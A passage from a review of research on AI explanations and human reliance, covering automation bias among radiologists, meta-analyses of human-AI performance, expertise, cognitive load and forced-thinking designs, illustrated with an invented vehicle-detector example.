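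Researchers can easily credit an explanation with a benefit that came from the AI's advice. In the experiment on meals, people were right 46% of the time with no AI, 68% with its advice and 74% with its advice and an explanation. The advice accounts for 22 of the 28 percentage points, so comparing only the first and last figures would greatly exaggerate the value of the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) avoids this problem by revealing the prediction and the explanation in separate stages.

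Tests of reliance also have gaps. Neither ratio counts the eight cases in which the operator and the detector are both wrong, although those may be the most dangerous. Asking the operator for a first answer may also change her behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to commit to a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. Operators may therefore seem more careful in such a trial than they will be at a console that doesn't ask for a first answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI.

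Even perfect reliance doesn't prove that an operator understands the system, because she may know the right answer from other sources. To test understanding as well as results, a tester should combine a reliance test, which shows whether the operator makes good use of the detector, with changed inputs, which show whether she knows what it responds to.

### What the combined studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the largest synthesis of experiments from the early 2020s. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the evidence predates today's systems by several years. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

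Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in performance in standard deviations, so results from different tasks can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

Who was better at the task to begin with did matter. People and AI together beat either alone when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used an AI with 73% accuracy on two tasks. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and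 colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

The finding on explanations is weaker than it may sound, because it compares experiments that offered explanations with others that did not, and those experiments also differed in their tasks, systems and participants. It is also about performance, and people may learn something about a system without performing better. However, it agrees with an earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022). According to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, that meta-analysis showed that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing beyond the AI's prediction.

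Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 cases, without practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

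Among results with explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), although the interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. One reading is that explanations become useful when people can find out which ones go with wrong answers.

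This evidence is promising but tentative. The estimate for explanations with feedback rests on 24 results, and none of the studies gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that make this comparison. Evidence on language models is also unsettled. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found possible benefits on some tasks and much uncertainty.

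### How an average can hide opposite effects

An average near zero may mean that explanations do very little, or that they help in some cases and harm in others. In the worked example, B's one-point advantage over A combines four more correct acceptances with three fewer caught errors. In the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, the estimates with and without feedback are about the same size but have opposite signs.

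An average can also hide differences between people. In an invented example, 100 operators each judge vehicles with 70% accuracy. An explanation raises 50 of them to 78%, because they can see when it makes no sense, and lowers the other 50 to 64%, because they find it convincing whatever it shows. The average rises only to 71%, so a ministry might conclude that the explanation is harmless and nearly useless, although it makes a large difference to every operator. If everyone on the night shift belongs to the second group, that shift's accuracy falls by six points.

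Vaccaro and colleagues estimated that 97.7% of the variation in their main results reflected real differences between the results rather than sampling chance. But these differences are between experiments, so they may come from the task or the AI as well as from the people. They are consistent with opposite effects on different people but don't prove that such effects exist. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) addresses differences between people more directly, noting that certain kinds of explanation have led to significant over-reliance "for some people".

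To find such effects, researchers have to test the same people with and without explanations, on enough cases to tell a real change from luck. In a set of 20 cases, one lucky guess raises a score by five percentage points. An operator whose true accuracy stayed at 70% would often appear to gain or lose ten points between two sets of that size. Measuring how well people catch the system's errors is even harder, because if someone sees only three errors, the number they catch could easily be due to chance.

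Researchers can learn more from the same number of cases by comparing groups they chose in advance, for example by expertise, since luck tends to even out within a group. If they pick the groups after seeing the scores, they will find people the explanation seems to have helped and others it seems to have harmed, even if it had no effect. Berger and colleagues also ask researchers to publish each participant's answers case by case, because most studies report only an average.

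## How does expertise change what a person understands?

Expertise in a system's subject matter and expertise in AI help people catch different mistakes. For example, an operator who knows military vehicles can look at an image and see that a launcher detector has mislabelled a crane truck. The engineer who built the detector may not see this, but he may work out from test results that it scores nearly every truck on sand too high.

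People with very different knowledge of a subject often use the same AI system. For example, *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) points out that ornithologists, hobbyists and students all use bird-identification apps, although the apps' AI models make mistakes. Much of the evidence on subject expertise comes from medicine, where researchers can compare specialists with less-trained doctors reading the same images.

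### Experts who receive wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from hospitals in the United States and Canada. The second group often reviews chest X-rays but has less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight patients, using an X-ray, a short case history and advice for each one. The advice was wrong for two patients. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system called CHEST-AI and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

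Among the radiologists, 28% rejected the wrong advice both times and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Among the other physicians, 17% rejected it both times and 42% were wrong both times. These shares imply that the radiologists resisted about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 38%, so specialist training gave only partial protection.

The radiologists rated the advice as lower quality when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect their accuracy. An expert who says she is sceptical of AI may therefore follow its wrong advice as readily as a colleague's.

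The experiment had no group that worked without advice, so some of the wrong diagnoses may have been the doctors' own mistakes. It also can't reliably show which individuals are easily misled, because each person received only two pieces of wrong advice.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists assigned mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA.

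| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists differed in accuracy by no more than three percentage points. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, though they still got most of these cases wrong. Testing only cases with correct suggestions would therefore make experience seem almost irrelevant.

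*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against generalising these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have encouraged the radiologists to trust the AI. The result for the very experienced group comes from only five people.

Experience gave better protection against false alarms in an experiment on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, with and without AI findings. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

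Each group had too few readers to conclude that very experienced readers are immune to false alarms. However, because this experiment measured what people concluded without the AI, it is better evidence than the X-ray study that the AI caused the inexperienced readers' errors.

The experiments on X-rays and mammograms are also several years old, and neither used a real AI system. They show how doctors responded to confident advice, but they don't measure how well today's software performs.

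### Who gains from an explanation

In the X-ray experiment, all the advice came with written findings. Two years later, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether showing doctors where to look would help. The study used the same eight X-rays with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. On half of the images, arrows marked the area that had led to the diagnosis. A radiologist had prepared the arrows, but some participants again believed the advice came from an AI.

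The arrows raised the accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of the radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). Only the first gain is statistically significant, but that is not enough to conclude that explanations help only non-specialists. The gains differ by little more than two points, and the published analysis did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. The radiologists also had less room to improve. With arrows and advice labelled as AI, they were right 94.6% of the time, compared with 86.8% for the non-radiologists.

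All the advice in this experiment was correct, so a doctor who agreed with all of it would have scored 100%. The arrows may have helped doctors see the abnormality for themselves, or just made the advice more convincing. If an arrow is equally convincing when it points to the wrong place, it would make a non-specialist's diagnoses worse. Gaube and colleagues accept that researchers still need to test explanations that accompany wrong advice.

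In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors predicted whether patients' disease would be brought under control, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases the doctors identified, rose in both groups, from 0.68 to 0.83 for the specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 for the other doctors.

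The non-specialists did slightly better at the start, so a specialist title may be a poor guide to skill at a particular prediction. The doctors received the predictions and explanations together, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed. The gains in sensitivity also came with slightly more false positives.

*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared two tasks whose subjects differed in how familiar they were to people. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person worked through 32 cases, making a prediction before and after seeing the model's. Some saw no explanation, while others saw similar past cases, counterfactuals, feature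 contributions (another name for feature attribution) or feature importance, which shows how much the model relies on each input in general.

Wang and Yin asked whether each explanation helped people understand the model, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, feature contributions met more of the three aims, but counterfactuals did not seem to help people trust the model to the right degree, even though people often use counterfactuals to explain their own decisions.

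One plausible reason is that people need to know something about the subject to use an explanation. If an explanation shows that altitude counted strongly towards a model's prediction of spruce, a forester can consider whether that makes sense for the region. Someone who doesn't know where spruce grows can only trust the explanation.

However, the two tasks differed in their data and questions as well as in their familiarity to participants. The participants' expertise was also partly self-perceived, and having opinions about crime, as many people do, doesn't make someone good at predicting who will reoffend. The experiment therefore supports the idea that subject knowledge makes explanations more useful, but it can't isolate the effect of that knowledge.

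### When guidance gets in the way

An explanation may help experts less because it tells them what they already know. Educational psychologists have found that such guidance can even make experts perform worse. Kalyuga and colleagues named this the expertise-reversal effect in a 2003 paper of that title. In earlier experiments with trainee electricians, beginners learned better from circuit diagrams with built-in written explanations, but more experienced trainees did better with the diagrams alone.

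The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory can handle only a little new information at once. A beginner doesn't already know how the circuit fits together, so the text saves her from working it out. An expert recognises the circuit immediately but still has to read the text and match it to what she knows. Similarly, a note that the launcher detector responded to "a long tube on the truck bed" may teach a recruit what to look for, but a vehicle specialist has already seen the tube, and reading the note may take one of the five seconds she has.

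*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports an experiment with a language model that found a pattern resembling this effect. The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and showed each of them eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right.

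Five groups of 25 people judged an AI's answers. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw the model's full intermediate text, a summary of that text, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Before each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answer correctly.

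| Could the person solve it? | Answer only | Full steps | Summary | Argument for | For and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know it" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might, with time | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| No | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

People who could not solve a problem, or needed more time, did better with every kind of explanation than without one. People who said they knew the solution did best when they saw only the answer. Their accuracy was about the same with the short summary, but much lower with the full steps or with arguments on both sides. This is consistent with the idea that long explanations burden people who don't need them.

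The evidence is weak, though. Each group made only about 200 judgements, spread over three levels of familiarity, and participants assessed their own ability. Only people who said they knew the solution had to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's. This may have made them better at judging the AI, whatever they knew. Neither this nor the self-assessment explains why their accuracy varied between explanations, but with so few judgements, the variation could be due to chance.

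Subject knowledge had a clearer effect on misplaced trust. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts as correct. Among people who saw only the answer, false trust was 29.2% for those who said they knew the solution and 54.3% for those who could not solve the problem. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, so the second group did no better than someone who accepted answers at random.

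The paper's figures do not support its further conclusion that showing the model's steps increases false trust. Across all levels of familiarity, false trust was 41.9% with the full steps and 47.3% with the answer alone. People in both groups accepted about 54% of the wrong answers, but the full steps made people accept more of the correct ones, 75.0% compared with 60.4%. Arguments for and against were the only explanation that both raised acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by several points, to 46.9%.

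### What knowledge of AI adds

We might expect an AI expert to read explanations more accurately because she knows how software produces them. That knowledge should matter for feature attribution, for example. A SHAP explanation takes the difference between the model's score for the current case and its average score over a set of comparison cases, and divides that difference among the inputs.

Suppose the launcher detector's average score is 0.30 and it gives one truck 0.87. The explanation might assign +0.30 to the truck's length, +0.32 to its shape and −0.05 to its speed. These add up to 0.57, the difference between 0.30 and 0.87.

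The +0.30 describes the effect of the vehicle's length on this score relative to the comparison cases. It doesn't mean that there is a 30% chance that the vehicle is a launcher because of its length, or that long vehicles are usually launchers. Length may count for a lot if the comparison set includes cars, but for almost nothing if it contains only long trucks. A vehicle specialist has no reason to know this, but a data scientist should.

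Many data scientists apparently misunderstand interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two such tools and surveyed another 197. One tool was the SHAP software, and the other built models that let people see the effect of each input on a graph. The tools were supposed to help data scientists find common problems in data and models, but the participants often trusted them too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

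People with AI training can also read too much into numbers. Ehsan and colleagues' *The Who in XAI*, which first appeared in 2021, compared students taking AI courses with online workers who had no AI background. Both groups watched simulated robots that explained their actions in different ways. One robot showed only the numerical values behind its choices, with no explanation of what they meant.

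People with and without an AI background both had unwarranted faith in the numbers in the robot's explanation, but for different reasons. Those with an AI background tended to associate numbers with logical reasoning and thought they could use them to diagnose the robot's behaviour. Those without one sometimes took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them.

The studies of doctors offer some weaker evidence about AI knowledge. Both relied on the doctors' own ratings of their knowledge, which may have little to do with what they knew. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, nothing that Gaube and colleagues measured about the doctors, including how much they said they knew about AI, significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who claimed more knowledge of AI were more accurate. But all the advice in that experiment was correct,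 so these doctors may just have been more willing to agree with it.

None of these studies tests the engineer's main advantage, his ability to investigate a system over many cases. He can put the same crane truck on sand, grass and snow and see how the score changes. AI expertise is probably more useful for that kind of work than for interpreting a single chart.

### Can experts learn what a system knows?

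An explanation can be accurate and still seem wrong to an expert. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, several users said the factors listed in the AI's explanation did not seem physiologically plausible. Implausible factors are sometimes a good reason to reject the advice, because the model has learned something irrelevant. But the model may also have found a real pattern that doctors haven't recognised yet, and the user can't tell which has happened from the list alone.

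Chess is convenient for studying this problem because programs play far better than people and players can check whether a move works. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that were new to human players and teach them to four grandmasters.

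AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that accompanied a plan over several moves, favoring those that used few of the numbers. They kept a pattern only if it contained information missing from human games and they could teach it to another AI program. They then found positions in which each remaining pattern was strong and turned them into puzzles.

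The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles on their own. Next they saw the same puzzles with the moves AlphaZero had calculated, but without any explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four grandmasters improved, with scores rising from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. Each attempted 12 or 16 puzzles per round, and together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The smallest improvement was one more correct puzzle.

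In one puzzle, a grandmaster put his bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later. Once the grandmaster saw AlphaZero's line, he could explain why the detour was clever. He solved none of the four puzzles on this idea in the first round and two of four new ones in the last round.

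Teaching did not work for another idea, which was to gain space on the board even if that meant losing material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle in the first round but rejected its move in a new puzzle in the last round. Schut and colleagues suggest that priorities strong players have learned, such as bringing the king to safety early, can steer them away from AlphaZero's plans. Some grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on a puzzle and then chose a different move.

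The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, and the puzzles in the last round may have been easier. The researchers also chose ideas that seemed teachable. The results suggest that experts can learn some of a machine's knowledge, but they don't show how much of it people can learn.

Unlike most operators, the grandmasters could also study each position at length, and years of training let them recognise a plan from a sequence of moves. A beginner shown the same moves would probably have learned very little. The grandmasters' expertise let them learn from the system, although some of the habits that came with it made learning harder.

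### When expertise protects against error

An expert can catch a system's mistake only if she checks the case herself, so an expert who checks less often may catch no more mistakes than a novice. In an invented example, a vehicle specialist spots 95% of the detector's wrong labels when she examines the image, and a recruit spots 60%. If the specialist examines only half of the images because she trusts the detector, she catches 47.5% of its errors, about the same as the 48% the recruit catches by examining 80% of the images.

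Expertise also helps less when the system makes mistakes that experts tend to make themselves. In the 2021 X-ray experiment, wrong advice was especially harmful in two cases where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where doctors often miss disease. Similarly, if vehicle specialists regularly mistook a camouflaged truck for a launcher, a detector trained on their labels could learn the same mistake, and the specialists would have no reason to question its output.

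Subject expertise therefore protects best against error when the expert forms her own judgement and knows how to recognise the case. AI expertise protects against a different kind of error, such as a score that depends on sand, but only if the engineer tests for it. A force that uses the detector needs both kinds of expertise, though not necessarily in the same person.

If a requirement names an expert as the observer, it should specify what she must be an expert in. The trial should also include wrong labels, because differences in expertise may not show up without them.

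## How much explanation can people use under load?

A vehicle specialist who knows what to look for still needs time and attention to find it. If she is watching four video feeds, she may not get to the explanation beside the launcher detector's label, or she may miss something in the image while reading it.

### Working memory and two kinds of load

Working memory holds the information a person is currently using, such as a phone number while she dials it. Rudin's limit of seven items, give or take two, goes back to a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items. Experts can hold more information because they group more of it. For example, a specialist sees a launcher and its lowered tube as a single item.

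Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller developed from 1988, distinguishes the load of a task itself from the load added by its presentation. To tell a launcher from a crane truck, the operator has to compare the tube, the truck bed and the wheels, and no designer can remove that work without changing the task. But if the explanation appears on a second screen and refers to "vehicle 14", she also has to remember the number while she searches for the vehicle. An arrow pointing to the vehicle on the image would remove this extra work.

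Both kinds of load draw on the same working memory, so a clumsy display that does no harm in a quiet classroom may overload someone in combat. Showing more of a system's state can also add to the load, even if every item is useful.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, listed the flow of information among five things that designers of explanations should manage. They drew on earlier theory and on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. These interviews can show that people want such designs, but not that the designs work. There is little direct evidence in medicine generally. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found one study in which the size of an explanation affected cognitive load and another in which its structure did. Only one paper in the review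 examined how load affected people's view of an explanation's usefulness.

### How researchers measure load

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, a person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well she thinks she did, how hard she worked and how frustrated she felt. The questionnaire is easy to administer and works for almost any job. But one rating for a whole shift can hide the thirty seconds when the load was highest, and it doesn't show whether the load came from a hard task or a bad display. A low rating may also come from someone who has stopped checking the detector's labels and accepts them all.

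A secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light flashes, measures an operator's spare capacity while she works. If she takes 0.5 seconds to respond without an explanation on the screen and 0.9 seconds with one (invented figures), the explanation is probably using some of her spare attention. However, the light is itself a distraction, and an operator who decides to ignore it will seem more overloaded than she is.

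Response time is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a slow answer can come from careful checking, confusion or distraction. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a decision, saw the AI's suggestion and decided again. When the AI agreed with them, they took only 54% as long over the second decision as when it disagreed. Response time alone can't show whether they found those cases easy or saw no reason to read an explanation of an answer they already believed.

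A tester can separate task load from presentation load by changing only the display. None of the three measures separates them by itself.

### The apartment experiments

The final 2021 version of *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression model, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results.

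Some participants were given a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others were given one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group had a clear model, which showed the number attached to each feature, and the other half had a black box. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the researchers had built the models to give the same predictions for nearly all of the apartments. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from the presentation.

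The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The others practiced on ten apartments. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

People with the clear two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. People with the clear eight-feature model guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw a black box, so showing them the whole calculation had made the model harder to predict. The average error differed by up to $129,000 between groups, for apartments that sold for $1.2 million on average.

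Predicting a model's output more accurately did not lead people to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the eight-feature black box, although they would have been more accurate had they copied either model. They still did better than people without a model.

The last two apartments were chosen to mislead people who relied on the model. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People with a clear model could see that figure, which was enough to spot the problem, yet they stayed closer to the model's price of $1.5 million than people with a black box did. Those with the clear two-feature model gave an average of $1.48 million. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with any model made larger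 errors on it than people without one, and people with a clear model made the largest.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices cut to a tenth, in case New York prices had confused the participants, and got much the same results. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, had a different result. This time participants estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and those with a clear model corrected its large errors just as well as the others did.

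The researchers suggested two explanations for the difference. People in the first two experiments may have anchored on their own guess of the model's prediction, which was higher if they understood the model well. Or the numbers on the screen may have distracted them from the odd combination of rooms, which people in the third experiment had already had a chance to notice.

A fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and therefore that anchor. People with a clear model still corrected less of the error than people with a black box. But when people saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, the two groups did about equally well. This favours the attention explanation, although the researchers didn't track where anyone looked. By overload they mean visual overload, where items on a screen compete for attention, not a full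 working memory.

The participants were lay people, the model was simple and only a few apartments were unusual, so the results may not carry over to a trained operator using an image detector. They do show that seeing a model's workings does not always help. The remedy may also be harder to apply outside the lab, because the researchers knew which apartments were unusual. A detector would have to recognise by itself that a truck was unlike those in its training photographs.

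### Longer explanations and new terms

Explanations can also vary in length and vocabulary. Suppose the detector comes with written rules. One rule could define a "heavy carrier" as a truck with at least four axles and a reinforced bed, and later rules could either use that term or repeat the whole description. Using the term makes the rules shorter, but the reader has to learn and remember it.

Narayanan and colleagues tested how the complexity of an explanation affects its readers in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018). According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), 100 people took part. Extra lines slowed readers the most, and repeated terms had a smaller effect. Readers also took longer when the explanation defined new concepts separately than when it left them implicit. Satisfaction fell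 as the explanations became more complex.

Accuracy changed much less, because people made up for harder explanations by taking more time. That works for people who have time to spare, but an operator with a deadline can't take longer, so she may make mistakes or leave some of the explanation unread.

Lage and colleagues continued this work in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019). According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, lay people worked with models made of if-then rules, and both a model's size and the number of new concepts affected how well they could predict its output.

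### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat the reader of an explanation as someone who chooses, perhaps unconsciously, where to direct her attention, rather than someone who simply has too little of it. She can do the task herself, check the AI's answer or accept it. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

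In a simple model, an observer checks the AI's output when *p* × *L* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* is the observer's loss from a mistake and *c* is the effort of checking. In an invented example, an operator would spend up to 100 seconds to avoid one wrong label, and one label in five is wrong. Checking is then worth up to 20 seconds to her, assuming she always finds the error. She will look at an arrow that takes 5 seconds and skip a text that takes 40. If the detector improves until only one label in fifty is wrong, checking is worth up to 2 seconds, and she will skip the arrow too. *L* includes only her own loss, which may be much smaller than the loss to the people in the truck.

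Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with 731 people they recruited online from the United States. Participants looked at a maze and chose which of four exits was the real one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

The highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in small (10 by 10 squares) and medium (25 by 25) mazes. It reduced this over-reliance in the largest mazes (50 by 50), where solving the maze takes a long time but following a coloured line is quick.

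The researchers then gave the same path in words ("left, up, right" and so on). People accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The task and the information were identical, and only the effort of following the explanation had changed. The version that took the least effort turned the line blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

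Among 114 people, a 50-cent bonus for each correct maze also led to less over-reliance than a one-cent bonus. In a final experiment, 76 people placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to read and on explanations for harder mazes.

This account makes sense of many earlier failures. People have little reason to read a list of a meal's ingredients if adding them up is as much work as judging the photograph. But mazes suit the theory unusually well, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the answer is right. A heat map over a truck doesn't prove that the AI identified the truck correctly. An arrow to the tube comes closer, since the operator can see whether there is a tube, but she still has to know whether a crane truck could carry something similar.

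The claim about rewards is also less certain than the claim about effort. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake followed wrong advice more often, the opposite of the maze result, though this was only a trend. One possible reason is that people who are afraid of making a mistake feel safer agreeing with the machine.

### Making people think first

A designer can make checking harder to avoid instead of making it easier. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of doing this, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In one, people had to press a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

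The analysis covered 199 American adults from Mechanical Turk. For each photograph of a meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The comparison groups either had no AI or saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forced thinking |
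|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking more than tripled the share of correct choices on meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals, and accuracy over all meals hardly changed. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forced thinking also led people to reject more of the AI's correct suggestions. The fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant for the whole decision, including the replacement.

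The benefit of forced thinking also depended on a person's Need for Cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forced thinking helped high and low scorers about equally on the simpler choice of what to remove. On the whole decision, high scorers improved from 2% to 11% correct, while the change for low scorers, from 3% to 6%, could easily be due to chance. Such a design may therefore widen the performance gap between operators.

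People rated the forced designs as more complex than immediate explanations, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. They also trusted and liked the forced designs slightly less, but those differences were not statistically significant. They rated the task as almost equally difficult under both. Participants who found the task harder were better at choosing the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, while those who trusted the AI more were worse at it. A buyer who chooses the display that operators find easiest may therefore be choosing one that lets them stop thinking about the task.

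### Decisions against the clock

Asking someone to decide first takes time, which emergency doctors and operators may not have. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency-medicine providers, describes an earlier experiment that compared showing AI recommendations before and after a person's first decision. Under time pressure, people who saw the recommendation first answered faster, with similar accuracy, which favours showing it immediately. However, average accuracy can be similar even if people make more mistakes when the AI is wrong, and those are the mistakes Buçinca and colleagues wanted to prevent.

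Extra time also has mixed effects. In another experiment in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, people with more time were more likely to give up their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. In *Raising the Stakes*, people who took longer were more likely to stick to their own answer, whether their answer or the AI's was correct. Participants in the second study chose how long to think, so its result may only mean that people take longer over advice they already doubt.

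The form of an explanation strongly affects how long people spend on a decision. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, the second decision took 1.9 times as long when the important features were highlighted as when there was no explanation. It took 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the same information and 4.0 times as long with a written description. Written explanations, the slowest form to use, are also becoming the easiest to supply because language models can produce them with little effort.

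Explanations may also slow people down without making them more accurate, as the persuasive texts did in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (May 2026). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (April 2026) concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support. The older experiments used simple or simulated systems, but the newer ones give little reason to think that better-written explanations have removed the problem.

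### A time budget

In an invented example, the launcher detector nominates 40 vehicles an hour, which gives the operator 90 seconds to review each one. She spends 50 seconds viewing the image and 15 recording her decision, which leaves 25 seconds. The manufacturer adds a written explanation that takes 40 seconds to read, 15 more than she has.

| What the operator does | Average seconds per vehicle | Vehicles an hour |
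|---|---|---|
| Reads no explanations | 65 | 40, with time to spare |
| Reads every explanation | 105 | About 34 |
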